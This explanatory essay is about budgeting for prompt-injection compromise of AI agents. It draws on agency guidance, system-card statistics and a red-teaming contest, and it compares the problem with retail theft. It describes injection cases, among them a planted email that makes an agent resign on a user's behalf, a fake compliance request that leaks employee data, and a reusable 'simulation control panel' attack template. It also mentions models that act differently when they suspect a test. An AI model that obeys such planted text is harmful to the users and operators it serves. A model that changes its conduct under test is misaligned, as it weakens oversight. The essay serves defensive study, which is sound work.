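# Designing autonomous agents around an accepted rate of compromise

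## What does it mean to accept a rate of compromise?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser, a code shell or a payment service. The operator is the business or person that deploys the agent and sets its permissions. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, including incoming mail, web pages, customer messages and shared files. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can plant instructions in it, which is called *prompt injection*, and sometimes the agent follows them. A *compromise* occurs when an outsider manipulates the agent, through prompt injection or otherwise, into taking a harmful action.

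No existing defence reliably prevents every compromise, so any operator who deploys agents will have some rate of compromise, even if nobody has estimated it. Accepting a rate means acknowledging this in advance, deciding how much loss is tolerable, and putting limits around the agent that keep losses near that level. Shops have long handled theft this way, and card networks do the same with fraud.

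### How an agent acts on text

A language model only produces text, so it relies on other software to send an email or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how this is arranged. The developer specifies which tools exist and what inputs each one takes, and the model emits a structured request, such as to send a given message to a given address. The surrounding code runs the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces either another request or a final answer. On a long task, this loop can run for dozens of rounds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that operators intend these systems to work without continuous human intervention, and that some agents create further agents for parts of a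 task.

The surrounding code does not have to execute the model's tool requests. Together AI, a company that serves models to developers, says in its documentation that "a tool request is not authorization." Most of the limits an operator can impose on a manipulated agent apply at this point, before a request is executed, because the check there can be ordinary software that the wording of an email cannot manipulate.

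The model itself is easier to manipulate. It generates each request from the whole conversation so far, including the operator's instructions, the user's wishes, and whatever the tools have fetched. All of this arrives as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from material to work on.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found while testing the agent in its Atlas browser. An attacker, who needs only the user's email address and no password, sends the user an email with instructions for the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent finds the email, treats the planted text as an order,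 and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as a box for a name, and the database executes them. Developers largely ended the problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never runs the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. Parameterised queries work because a database distinguishes data from instructions. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to favour the operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data,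 but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between the two.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. They consider a model that passes trusted and untrusted text through the same processing, and ask how well the best possible detector could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, which of the two sources it came from. If both sources are equally likely, the detector's error is

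error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they have identical distributions, 1 if they never overlap. The error reaches zero only when TV is exactly 1. At the model's input it cannot be 1, since the word "send" gets the same numerical code whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the codes, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not prove it, which is the soft spot in the argument. They add that finite training cannot certify a model against the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content.

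The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfection, but it does not show that the rate of compromise must be high. A TV of 0.998 would leave the detector wrong once in a thousand cases, and much more has to go wrong before a mistake about the source of some text leads to a stolen payment. The theorem also does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls go through. The proof therefore supports placing a firm limit outside the model, as the programmers' documentation recommends.

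### The confusable deputy

Security engineers have long used the term *confused deputy* for a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The original case involved a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A customer who had no right to change those records ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, so the customer didn't have to break in.

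An agent with wide permissions can end up in the compiler's position with more at stake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical firm that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent performed every step, the logs look normal, which delays discovery.

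Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, for example by making each request carry its own permission, which would have prevented the customer from pointing the compiler at the billing file. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that no equivalent repair exists. He sees "a good chance" that developers will never properly mitigate prompt injection, and advises security teams to treat it as a lasting residual risk that no product will remove. He says designers should assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and should focus on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice.

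He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange on the social network X between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from a stranger could then do only what the operator would let the stranger do. The rule is appealingly simple, but according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

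The NCSC has held this position since. In May 2026, it told organisations to plan for failure and said that an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### OpenAI's argument for limiting the damage

OpenAI, which sells agents, has reached much the same view from a different starting point. Its essay *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) begins with how the attacks have changed. Early attacks could be as simple as a line in a Wikipedia article addressed to any AI that visited the page, and models often obeyed. Newer models mostly ignore such lines, so attackers have turned to social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories. The essay reproduces a 2025 email, reported to OpenAI by outside researchers, that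 reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Among some believable tasks, the email includes a claim that the reader's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

The essay then discusses the "AI firewall" that many vendors recommend, a classifier meant to inspect incoming text and block anything malicious. To catch the restructuring email, the classifier would have to work out whether the meeting took place and whether the compliance system is real. This means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks.

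Firms already employ staff whom outsiders regularly try to deceive, and they expect some of those attempts to succeed. OpenAI's example is a customer support worker who can give refunds and gift cards for late or damaged deliveries. Some customers will claim that a refund never arrived, and some will make threats. The worker has rules to follow, but because someone will still mislead the worker, software that the worker cannot override limits how much each customer can get back and flags likely phishing emails. The same limits apply if an AI agent does the job. A successful lie costs the firm some refunds it did not owe, but the limit keeps the loss small enough for the firm to survive.

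OpenAI concludes that designers should constrain the impact of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". One such constraint in ChatGPT is a check called Safe Url, which looks for cases where the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. When it finds one, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

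The comparison with human staff has critics. OpenAI had already likened prompt injection to scams in its December 2025 post on Atlas, where it called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and the news site The Decoder called that comparison misleading. Agents and human staff differ in at least one large way, since a text that deceives one agent may deceive every agent running the same model, while a con that works on one support worker may fail on the next. A limit on each agent's refunds caps the loss from one deceived agent, so a firm with a thousand agents also needs a limit on its total losses. This difference complicates OpenAI's argument but does not refute it, because the less agents resemble human staff, the less an operator can rely on their judgement.

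### Prevent, refuse or budget

An operator facing this residual risk can try to prevent every compromise, refuse to use an agent for the task, or budget for losses.

Prevention is still improving. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described an automated attacker that the company uses to train its models, and reported that the newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. Instructions hidden in content that the agents processed succeeded more often, about 3% to 4% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The automated attacker also targeted a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cancel another customer's order and to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest the system allowed, which was too low a limit to help. Few people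 now defend prevention as a complete strategy. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports broad agreement among researchers that prompt injection is, in practice, "not solvable, only containable".

Refusal makes sense where even a single compromise would be unacceptable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to refusal, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a partial refusal, an optional setting for users who handle sensitive material that switches off features including live web access, file downloads and agent mode.

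Budgeting suits the cases in between, where the operator loses money or time to a compromise but can recover. The NCSC and OpenAI both tell designers to limit the damage, but don't say how much damage would be acceptable. Budgeting goes further because it requires the operator to set that amount.

An operator who accepts a rate of compromise still has reason to prevent attacks. A model that resists more attacks causes smaller losses under the same limits, so the operator can budget less for losses or give the agent more freedom. An operator can also combine all three attitudes by keeping agents away from payroll, budgeting for wrongful refunds, and installing every improvement in the model as it comes out. OpenAI describes its protection against leaks through web links as one layer among several, and as "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix", because attackers adapt.

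Budgeting does need some fixed terms.

- The *compromise rate* is the number of compromises per unit of real use, say per thousand customer conversations; it depends on how often attackers try as well as how often they succeed.
- A *loss budget* is the amount an operator decides in advance it will lose to compromise over a period, with a stated response when the money is gone.
- A *spending cap* is a limit, which software outside the model enforces, on the money an agent can move per transaction, per period or per payee.
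- A *reversal window* is the period after an action during which someone can still undo it.
- The *blast radius* is everything a compromised agent can reach or damage with the permissions it holds.
- *Exposure* is the most an operator can lose before someone or something stops a compromise, given the caps and the time it takes to notice.

The blast radius of a compromised agent is usually wider than its budget suggests. In interim advice from August 2026, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations to include an agent's passwords, access keys and logged-in sessions in its blast radius. A refund agent that can look up orders can also leak names and home addresses. A spending cap doesn't prevent or limit such leaks, which can't be reversed.

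## How often are agents compromised, and how well can the rate be known?

To budget for compromise, an operator needs to estimate how often it happens. Laboratories mostly publish a different figure, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which a manipulation works. Even for a single model, this rate can vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model in September, gives rates from under 0.1% to 57%, depending on who attacked, how many tries they had, and what software surrounded the model.

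### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents running on 13 models, whose names the organisers hid, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

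In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the attacker has written one of the messages in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary. In most scenarios, ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer concealed it.

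Attackers compromised every model in the contest. Their attempts succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). They compromised Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate until the contest ended, so attackers had not run out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call to provoke. A real attacker usually knows much less. For an operator, though, the rates also undercount harmful actions, since an attack generally had to both do the harm and hide it to succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the concealment test.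 Opus 4.5's answers revealed the attack more often, so its 0.5% success rate corresponds to a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A payment to a thief loses the same amount whether or not the agent mentions it, although a user who reads about it may have time to undo it.

All 13 models are now at least a generation old, and the levels will have dated faster than the findings about how attacks spread. Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A single participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and these succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who can beat the strongest model can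 therefore probably beat most of the rest, and a firm that spreads its agents across several vendors buys less protection than it might expect. (Failures that arrive together also make a loss budget harder to set.)

### One attempt or two hundred

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built. Shade attacked a coding agent 200 times in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

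The attempt-level rate is the relevant one for an attacker who sends one email and moves on, while the scenario-level rate is relevant when an attacker can send 200 variants unnoticed. An operator can bring its risk closer to the attempt-level rate by using software that blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages.

An average over attempts can also be far from the rate in every individual scenario. In a companion test, Shade attacked agents that operate a computer through its screen, and succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios. All of the successes, about 15, came in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The rate in the other 13 was zero.

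A standard formula connects a single attempt to many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of attacks collected in its competitions. Anthropic and others report how often these attacks succeed within one, ten and fifteen attempts. Fable 5.1's rate is 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for fifteen, compared with the 1.5% the formula predicts for fifteen. The table compares predicted and measured rates for several models. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from Anthropic's July card, which used a smaller version of the benchmark, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from an older Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder.

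| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the rate every time, probably because some scenarios are easier to break than others. Suppose that attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in 10 scenarios out of 100 and never succeed in the other 90. The average rate is 1% per attempt, from which the formula predicts that 14% of scenarios will be broken after 15 attempts. The true figure is 7.9%, and it can't exceed 10% however many attempts the attacker makes. In the ten vulnerable scenarios, though, the chance of compromise after 15 attempts is 79%.

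For Fable 5.1, rounding explains the gap. Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, from which the formula predicts 1.05%. Five successes are too few to show whether successes cluster, so the agreement is only weak evidence that attempts are independent. The count is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. The average combines kinds of agent with very different rates. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time against agents that operate a screen, 0.3% against coding agents, and 0.0% against agents that only call tools.

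The formula can also underestimate the risk of compromise, because it gives the fifteenth attempt the same chance of success as the first, even though a person or program that learns from its failures gets better with each attempt. Gray Swan's benchmark doesn't measure this improvement because it replays fixed attacks.

### Zero out of 129

The most optimistic reading of the 2026 results is based on a browser test. Anthropic ran Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 environments, each containing an attack that the agent was certain to see, and allowed ten attempts in each. It turned on *auto mode*, which uses probes to flag text in tool results that looks like a planted instruction and a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. No attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* concluded that the model was nearly immune within Anthropic's own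 software. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, said that layered defences bring the attack success rate to "~0".

The *rule of three* estimates how high the true success rate of attacks could be when none succeeded in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For 129 environments the bound is 3/129, or 2.3%, so an agent that a patient attacker could compromise in one of every 43 environments could still have produced this result.

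Counting all 1,290 attempts instead would give a bound of 0.23%, but ten attempts in one environment are not independent trials, as the screen test's single weak scenario showed. The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the agent will meet later. But Anthropic's staff curated these environments, and an operator's own inbox or supplier portal may be easier or harder to attack.

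Both the model and the safeguards contributed to Opus 5's result of zero compromises. With the safeguards off, attackers compromised it in 11 of the 129 environments. They compromised Mythos 5, a larger Anthropic model, in 71 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. The Mythos 5 result is good evidence for auto mode, and better evidence than the Opus 5 result, because the safeguards had far more attacks to stop. Attackers compromised the older Opus 4.8 in 81 environments without safeguards and in one with them.

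In the September card, Fable 5.1 also scored zero with auto mode on, in a browser test with 110 environments. That zero measures how well the defence stops attacks that were not written for it. Anthropic says the attacks were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to later models, and the card describes no stage at which the attackers could revise their text after auto mode blocked it.

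### The same model with different software around it

In September, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of coding attempts against Fable 5.1, more than three times its rate against Opus 5, even though Fable 5.1 had just set the record on Gray Swan's benchmark. Fable 5.1 comes with a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and redirects them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Coding tasks containing an attack triggered it constantly. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid answer, and Shade succeeded against 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The safeguard against misuse had made the system easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

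The same change moved Opus 5's rate on the coding test from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when the test first counted hand-offs. Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of Opus 5's requests. Sonnet 5 never hands requests over, and its rate stayed at 0.3%. This suggests that the hand-offs caused the rise, since a change in the attacker or the scenarios would probably have moved Sonnet 5's rate too.

Fable 5.1's own rate of compromise could be higher than the observed 0 out of 369. If the requests were independent, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.8%. But the requests were not a random sample, because the classifier had already removed those that looked most like hacking. Gray Swan had also trained Shade on earlier Claude models and then run it unchanged on the new ones, which makes the new models look harder to compromise than they are.

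How often an agent is compromised also depends on how text reaches it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a prompt. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains the difference. When an agent fetches a web page, the software labels the page as the result of a tool call, which signals to the model that the text came from elsewhere. When an employee pastes a customer's complaint into the chat box, the complaint has no such label because it arrives as part of the employee's own message. An operator can accidentally create the same problem by writing software that inserts each incoming email directly into the prompt.

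Good results on one test often fail to carry over to another. In June, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reported the lowest rate of compromise of any model so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. A month later the same model, without safeguards, failed on 29.7% of browser attempts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* had already criticised the June card for giving weaker defences against injection little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 had earlier in the year withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.

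Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's cards because Anthropic publishes the most. A VentureBeat comparison in mid-2026 found that Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered one, with a single score, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since reported more. It found that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3% to 4% of the time, which agrees with Gray Swan's 3.1% for a single attempt on that model. A more persistent attacker could expect a success rate of 20.0%, which Gray Swan found for fifteen attempts.

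### A stronger attacker

The second coding test in the September card is the best evidence against the view that the problem is nearly solved. Gray Swan built a new version of Shade, trained it for longer on a wider variety of attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The figures below are shares of attempts, with the models' extended reasoning on.

| Model | Older Shade | Older Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
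|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Only the attacker changed between the first column and the third. Opus 5's compromise rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and it went from looking safer than Fable 5.1 to looking less safe. Sonnet 5's rate rose from near zero to about one attempt in five. The probes cut most of the rates by well over half, but they hardly helped Sonnet 5. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in all 40 against Opus 5.

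Attackers have long studied published defences and designed attacks around them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, gave this pattern its name. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. A low rate therefore describes only the attacker that existed when it was measured, which for Opus 5's 0.56% was in July.

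There are still reasons for optimism. Anthropic calls the threat model "highly permissive", which is fair because the new Shade was scored on the same scenarios it trained on. Real attackers don't know the details of their target and risk discovery each time they try. Hand-offs also distort this test. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through a request handed off to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself was compromised, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below about 0.1%, with the same reservations about how the classifier sorted the requests. Some attacks did succeed directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5. The table includes the probes but leaves out auto mode's second layer, the classifier that blocks tool calls, so it does not refute Cherny's claim about all the layers together.

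Attack success rates are clearly falling. On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, success within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its direct successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a further improvement, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports one for the cheap Haiku 5.5, which matters because operators tend to run repetitive, high-volume work on cheap models. "Nearly solved" fairly describes how Anthropic's best configuration handles existing attacks. It is unknown how well that configuration would resist an attacker who trained against it, and the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% is a reason to expect a much higher success rate. A public bounty for breaking the current model with every safeguard on would test the claim more directly. Earlier cards included live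 contests against the newest model, and in July Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5.

### From the laboratory to the field

In each of these tests, someone is attacking. To get a compromise rate, an operator has to multiply by how often that happens:

compromises per month = attacks met per month × share of attacks that succeed

Neither the competition nor the system cards measured the first factor, how often agents meet attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues state that their rates are not real-world frequencies. The second factor, how often an attack succeeds, is also very uncertain. If a firm's agents handle 100,000 outside messages a month and one in a thousand carries an attack, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, they meet 100 attacks a month. The firm would then have about one compromise every fourteen months at the 0.07% that Fable 5.1 scored on Gray Swan's benchmark,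 two a month at the 2.05% for the older Shade with probes on, and thirteen a month at the 12.80% for the stronger Shade with probes on. If the true share of messages carrying attacks is ten times higher or lower, the number of compromises changes by the same factor.

The real rate of compromise for most firms today is probably nearer the low end, since few of the people who plant instructions in web pages and emails have access to an attacker like Shade. But that judgement depends on attackers' skill, which spreads as people copy each other's methods. In the competition, one person's template worked on nine models, and others could reuse it with much less skill than it took to invent.

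The two factors also depend on each other. Attackers look for profit, so an agent that can issue refunds will attract more attacks than one that summarises newsletters, and more still once a working method becomes known. The operator has some control over how many attacks an agent receives. An agent that reads only files written by the firm's own staff will receive few, however it scored in laboratory tests, whereas any stranger can send an attack to an agent with a public email address.

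Attacks also arrive in bunches. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. An average of two compromises a month may therefore mean a year with none, followed by many in a single afternoon.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, researchers examining the model's internal workings found signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The share was 32% for Opus 5. The audits covered general behaviour, not injection, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If a model that suspects a test also reads incoming text more warily, laboratory tests will underestimate how often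 injections succeed.

An operator can get a better estimate than other organizations' figures provide by planting harmless attacks among its agents' incoming messages and counting how many its filters catch. If the filters catch 80% of the planted attacks, and in the same month they flag 60 messages that staff confirm as real attacks, then about 75 real attacks arrived that month. This estimate will be too low if real attackers use methods that the planted messages don't imitate, which is likely for the attacks that matter most. By tracking what the agent does with each planted message, the operator can also measure how often attacks succeed against its own combination of model, tools and safeguards, and it can repeat the test whenever the vendor changes any of them.

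An operator can also use its own clean record to set an upper bound on the rate, but the bound depends on what share of compromises it would notice. By the rule of three, 10,000 conversations without a detected compromise put the rate below 3 in 10,000 if the operator would notice every compromise. The bound rises to 6 in 10,000 if it would notice half of them, and to 30 in 10,000 if it would notice one in ten. Most of the successful attacks in the competition left no sign in the agent's final answer, so an operator that relies on users to report odd behaviour should assume that it would notice only a small share.

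## How do shops and card networks live with theft and fraud?

Shops also miss most thefts as they happen, but they discover the losses later by counting their stock. *Shrinkage*, or shrink, is the gap between the stock in a retailer's records and the stock it actually has, usually given as a share of sales. Suppose a shop starts the year with goods worth £200,000 at shelf prices, takes delivery of another £1,000,000 worth, and sells £1,000,000 worth. Its records now show £200,000 of goods. If staff count only £184,000, the shop has lost £16,000, or 1.6% of sales.

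The count doesn't reveal the cause. Shoplifters, dishonest staff, short deliveries and pricing mistakes all leave the same gap, and the records themselves are unreliable. ECR Retail Loss' *Improving Inventory Record Accuracy Evidence and guidance to boost sales* (2026) says that over 60% of inventory records contain inaccuracies. (ECR Retail Loss is a research group that works with large retailers.)

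### What retailers lose

The best-known American figure for shrinkage comes from a survey of loss-prevention executives. The National Retail Federation's *Shrink Accounted for Over $112 Billion in Industry Losses in 2022* (2023) put the average at 1.6% of sales, up from 1.4% a year earlier. According to KQED, respondents attributed about 36% of it to outside thieves, 29% to their own employees and 27% to mistakes, and the rate had barely changed in a decade.

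The federation then dropped the survey after 32 editions. It told Retail Dive, a trade news site, that a broad study of shrinkage no longer captured the industry's main problems. Brand Elverston, a loss-prevention consultant, said that some major retailers skipped the survey's questions about shrinkage, and that the share of losses blamed on theft was a biased assumption because no retailer tracks its losses item by item.

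The National Retail Federation's *Retailers See Fraud Schemes Evolve as Shoplifting Declines, NRF Study Finds* (2026) reports 12.4% fewer shoplifting incidents in 2025 than in 2024, but gives no shrinkage rate. Appriss Retail, which sells loss-prevention software, estimates that the industry lost $90 billion to shrinkage in 2025, as Retail Dive reported in March 2026. That is less than the $112.1 billion of 2022, which was 1.6% of the roughly $7 trillion in total sales implied by the 2022 survey's figures. The 2025 rate depends on what counts as retail. The $90 billion is 1.3% of that same total, but 1.7% of the roughly $5.4 trillion implied by the federation's 2026 survey. The national rate may therefore have risen or fallen since 2022.

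British figures have the same problem. Retail Economics' *The Cost of Retail Crime* forecast shrinkage of 1.7% of sales for 2023, or £7.9 billion. The forecast, co-produced by the security company Thruvision, treats practically all missing stock as stolen rather than lost by mistake. The British Retail Consortium (BRC), the trade body, counts thefts instead. Its survey published in early 2025 reported over 20 million thefts, which cost £2.2 billion (BRC, 2025). A year later it counted 5.5 million, which cost nearly £400 million, according to Convenience Store (2026). Shop theft is very unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths in a year. The later figure covers only the thefts that shops detected, and BRC (2026) says it updated the survey and theft is still "firmly embedded".

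Individual retailers can manage without a reliable national rate, because each can repeat its own count by the same method and act when the result changes. Target's fell enough to add about 90 basis points to its margins, according to EMARKETER's *Shrink rates return to pre-pandemic levels at some retailers*. (A basis point is one hundredth of one per cent.)

Shops tolerate some theft deliberately. In the 2022 survey, 41% of American retailers said they authorised no employee to stop a shoplifter, a policy that more of them had adopted as violence increased. They would rather lose the goods than have someone hurt. Prevention is also expensive. The BRC's survey from early 2025 put the annual cost of British retail crime, including prevention, at £4.2 billion, and customer theft made up only about half of it.

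### Self-checkout as a grant of autonomy

Customers at self-checkout do a cashier's job with much less supervision, and retailers know roughly what that costs them. ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) lists lower labour costs first among the reasons for self-checkout's growth. Santiago Gallino told Knowledge at Wharton that shops were "basically transferring the labor to the customer".

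ECR estimates that when a retailer moves sales to fixed self-checkout machines, its unexplained losses rise by 1% of the value of those sales. If half of all sales move, losses rise by 0.5% of total sales. A grocer that was losing 1.5% of sales would then lose 2%, an increase of a third.

Later measurements are close to this. A 2026 University of Leicester study of 39 retailers, led by the criminologist Matt Hopkins, found that customers made 54% of transactions at self-checkout, and that store losses rose 22% on average in the first year after stores installed the machines. Stores with self-checkout lost 33% more than comparable stores without it, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026). Knowledge at Wharton estimates higher losses, 3.5% to 4% at self-checkout against less than 1% with cashiers, which would make the extra loss around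 three times ECR's estimate.

Losses rise steeply as shops give customers more freedom. Some shops let customers scan goods with a handheld device as they walk around. ECR Retail Loss's *Self-Checkout in Retail* put the extra loss from this at 10.4 basis points for every 1% of sales, about ten times the figure for fixed self-checkout machines.

At ECR's rate, a store with sales of €10 million that moves half of them to fixed machines should expect to lose another €50,000 a year. The store still gains if the machines save more in wages than this loss plus their own cost. Hopkins calls for stronger analysis of this trade-off, which suggests that many retailers have only a rough idea of whether the machines save them money overall.

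Most of the incidents are small. Customers miss a scan in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50. *Walkaways*, in which a customer leaves without paying for anything, are much rarer but cost €88 each. Missed scans therefore cost €25 to €120 per thousand transactions. Walkaways would cost as much if they happened only once in every 700 to 3,500 transactions, so a retailer that counted incidents but ignored their size would overlook a large part of its losses.

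Retailers' estimates of how much of this loss is theft range from 6% to 80%. They can reduce the losses without knowing the true share, because customers make a correction in more than 80% of cases when a prompt on the screen asks them to check or rescan an item. The prompt works on customers who made an honest mistake, and probably also on thieves who realise they have been detected.

In shops with handheld scanning, staff found errors in 2.88% of checks when they rescanned only part of a basket, and in 43.4% when they rescanned all of it. Unless staff chose much more suspicious baskets for the full rescans, the partial ones missed most of the errors. An operator that spot-checks a few steps of an agent's work could underestimate the agent's error rate by a similar factor.

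Some retailers decided that self-checkout cost too much. The American discount chain Dollar General had expanded it to more than 11,000 stores in 2022. The company later used AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of self-checkout purchases and identified the stores with the most theft and mis-scanned items. During 2024, it removed self-checkout from 12,000 stores (Fortune, 2025). The British grocer Booths had removed most of its machines in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024).

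Other retailers kept the machines but restricted their use. Dollar General set a limit of five items at its remaining machines and Target set a limit of ten, while some Walmart stores reserved self-checkout lanes for paying members and the company's delivery drivers (Nawrocki, 2024). An item limit caps what a shop can lose in one visit, and a members' lane admits only customers the shop can identify. The retailers generally denied that theft was the reason, and Target cited customer feedback, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Retailers rethinking self-checkout strategy*.

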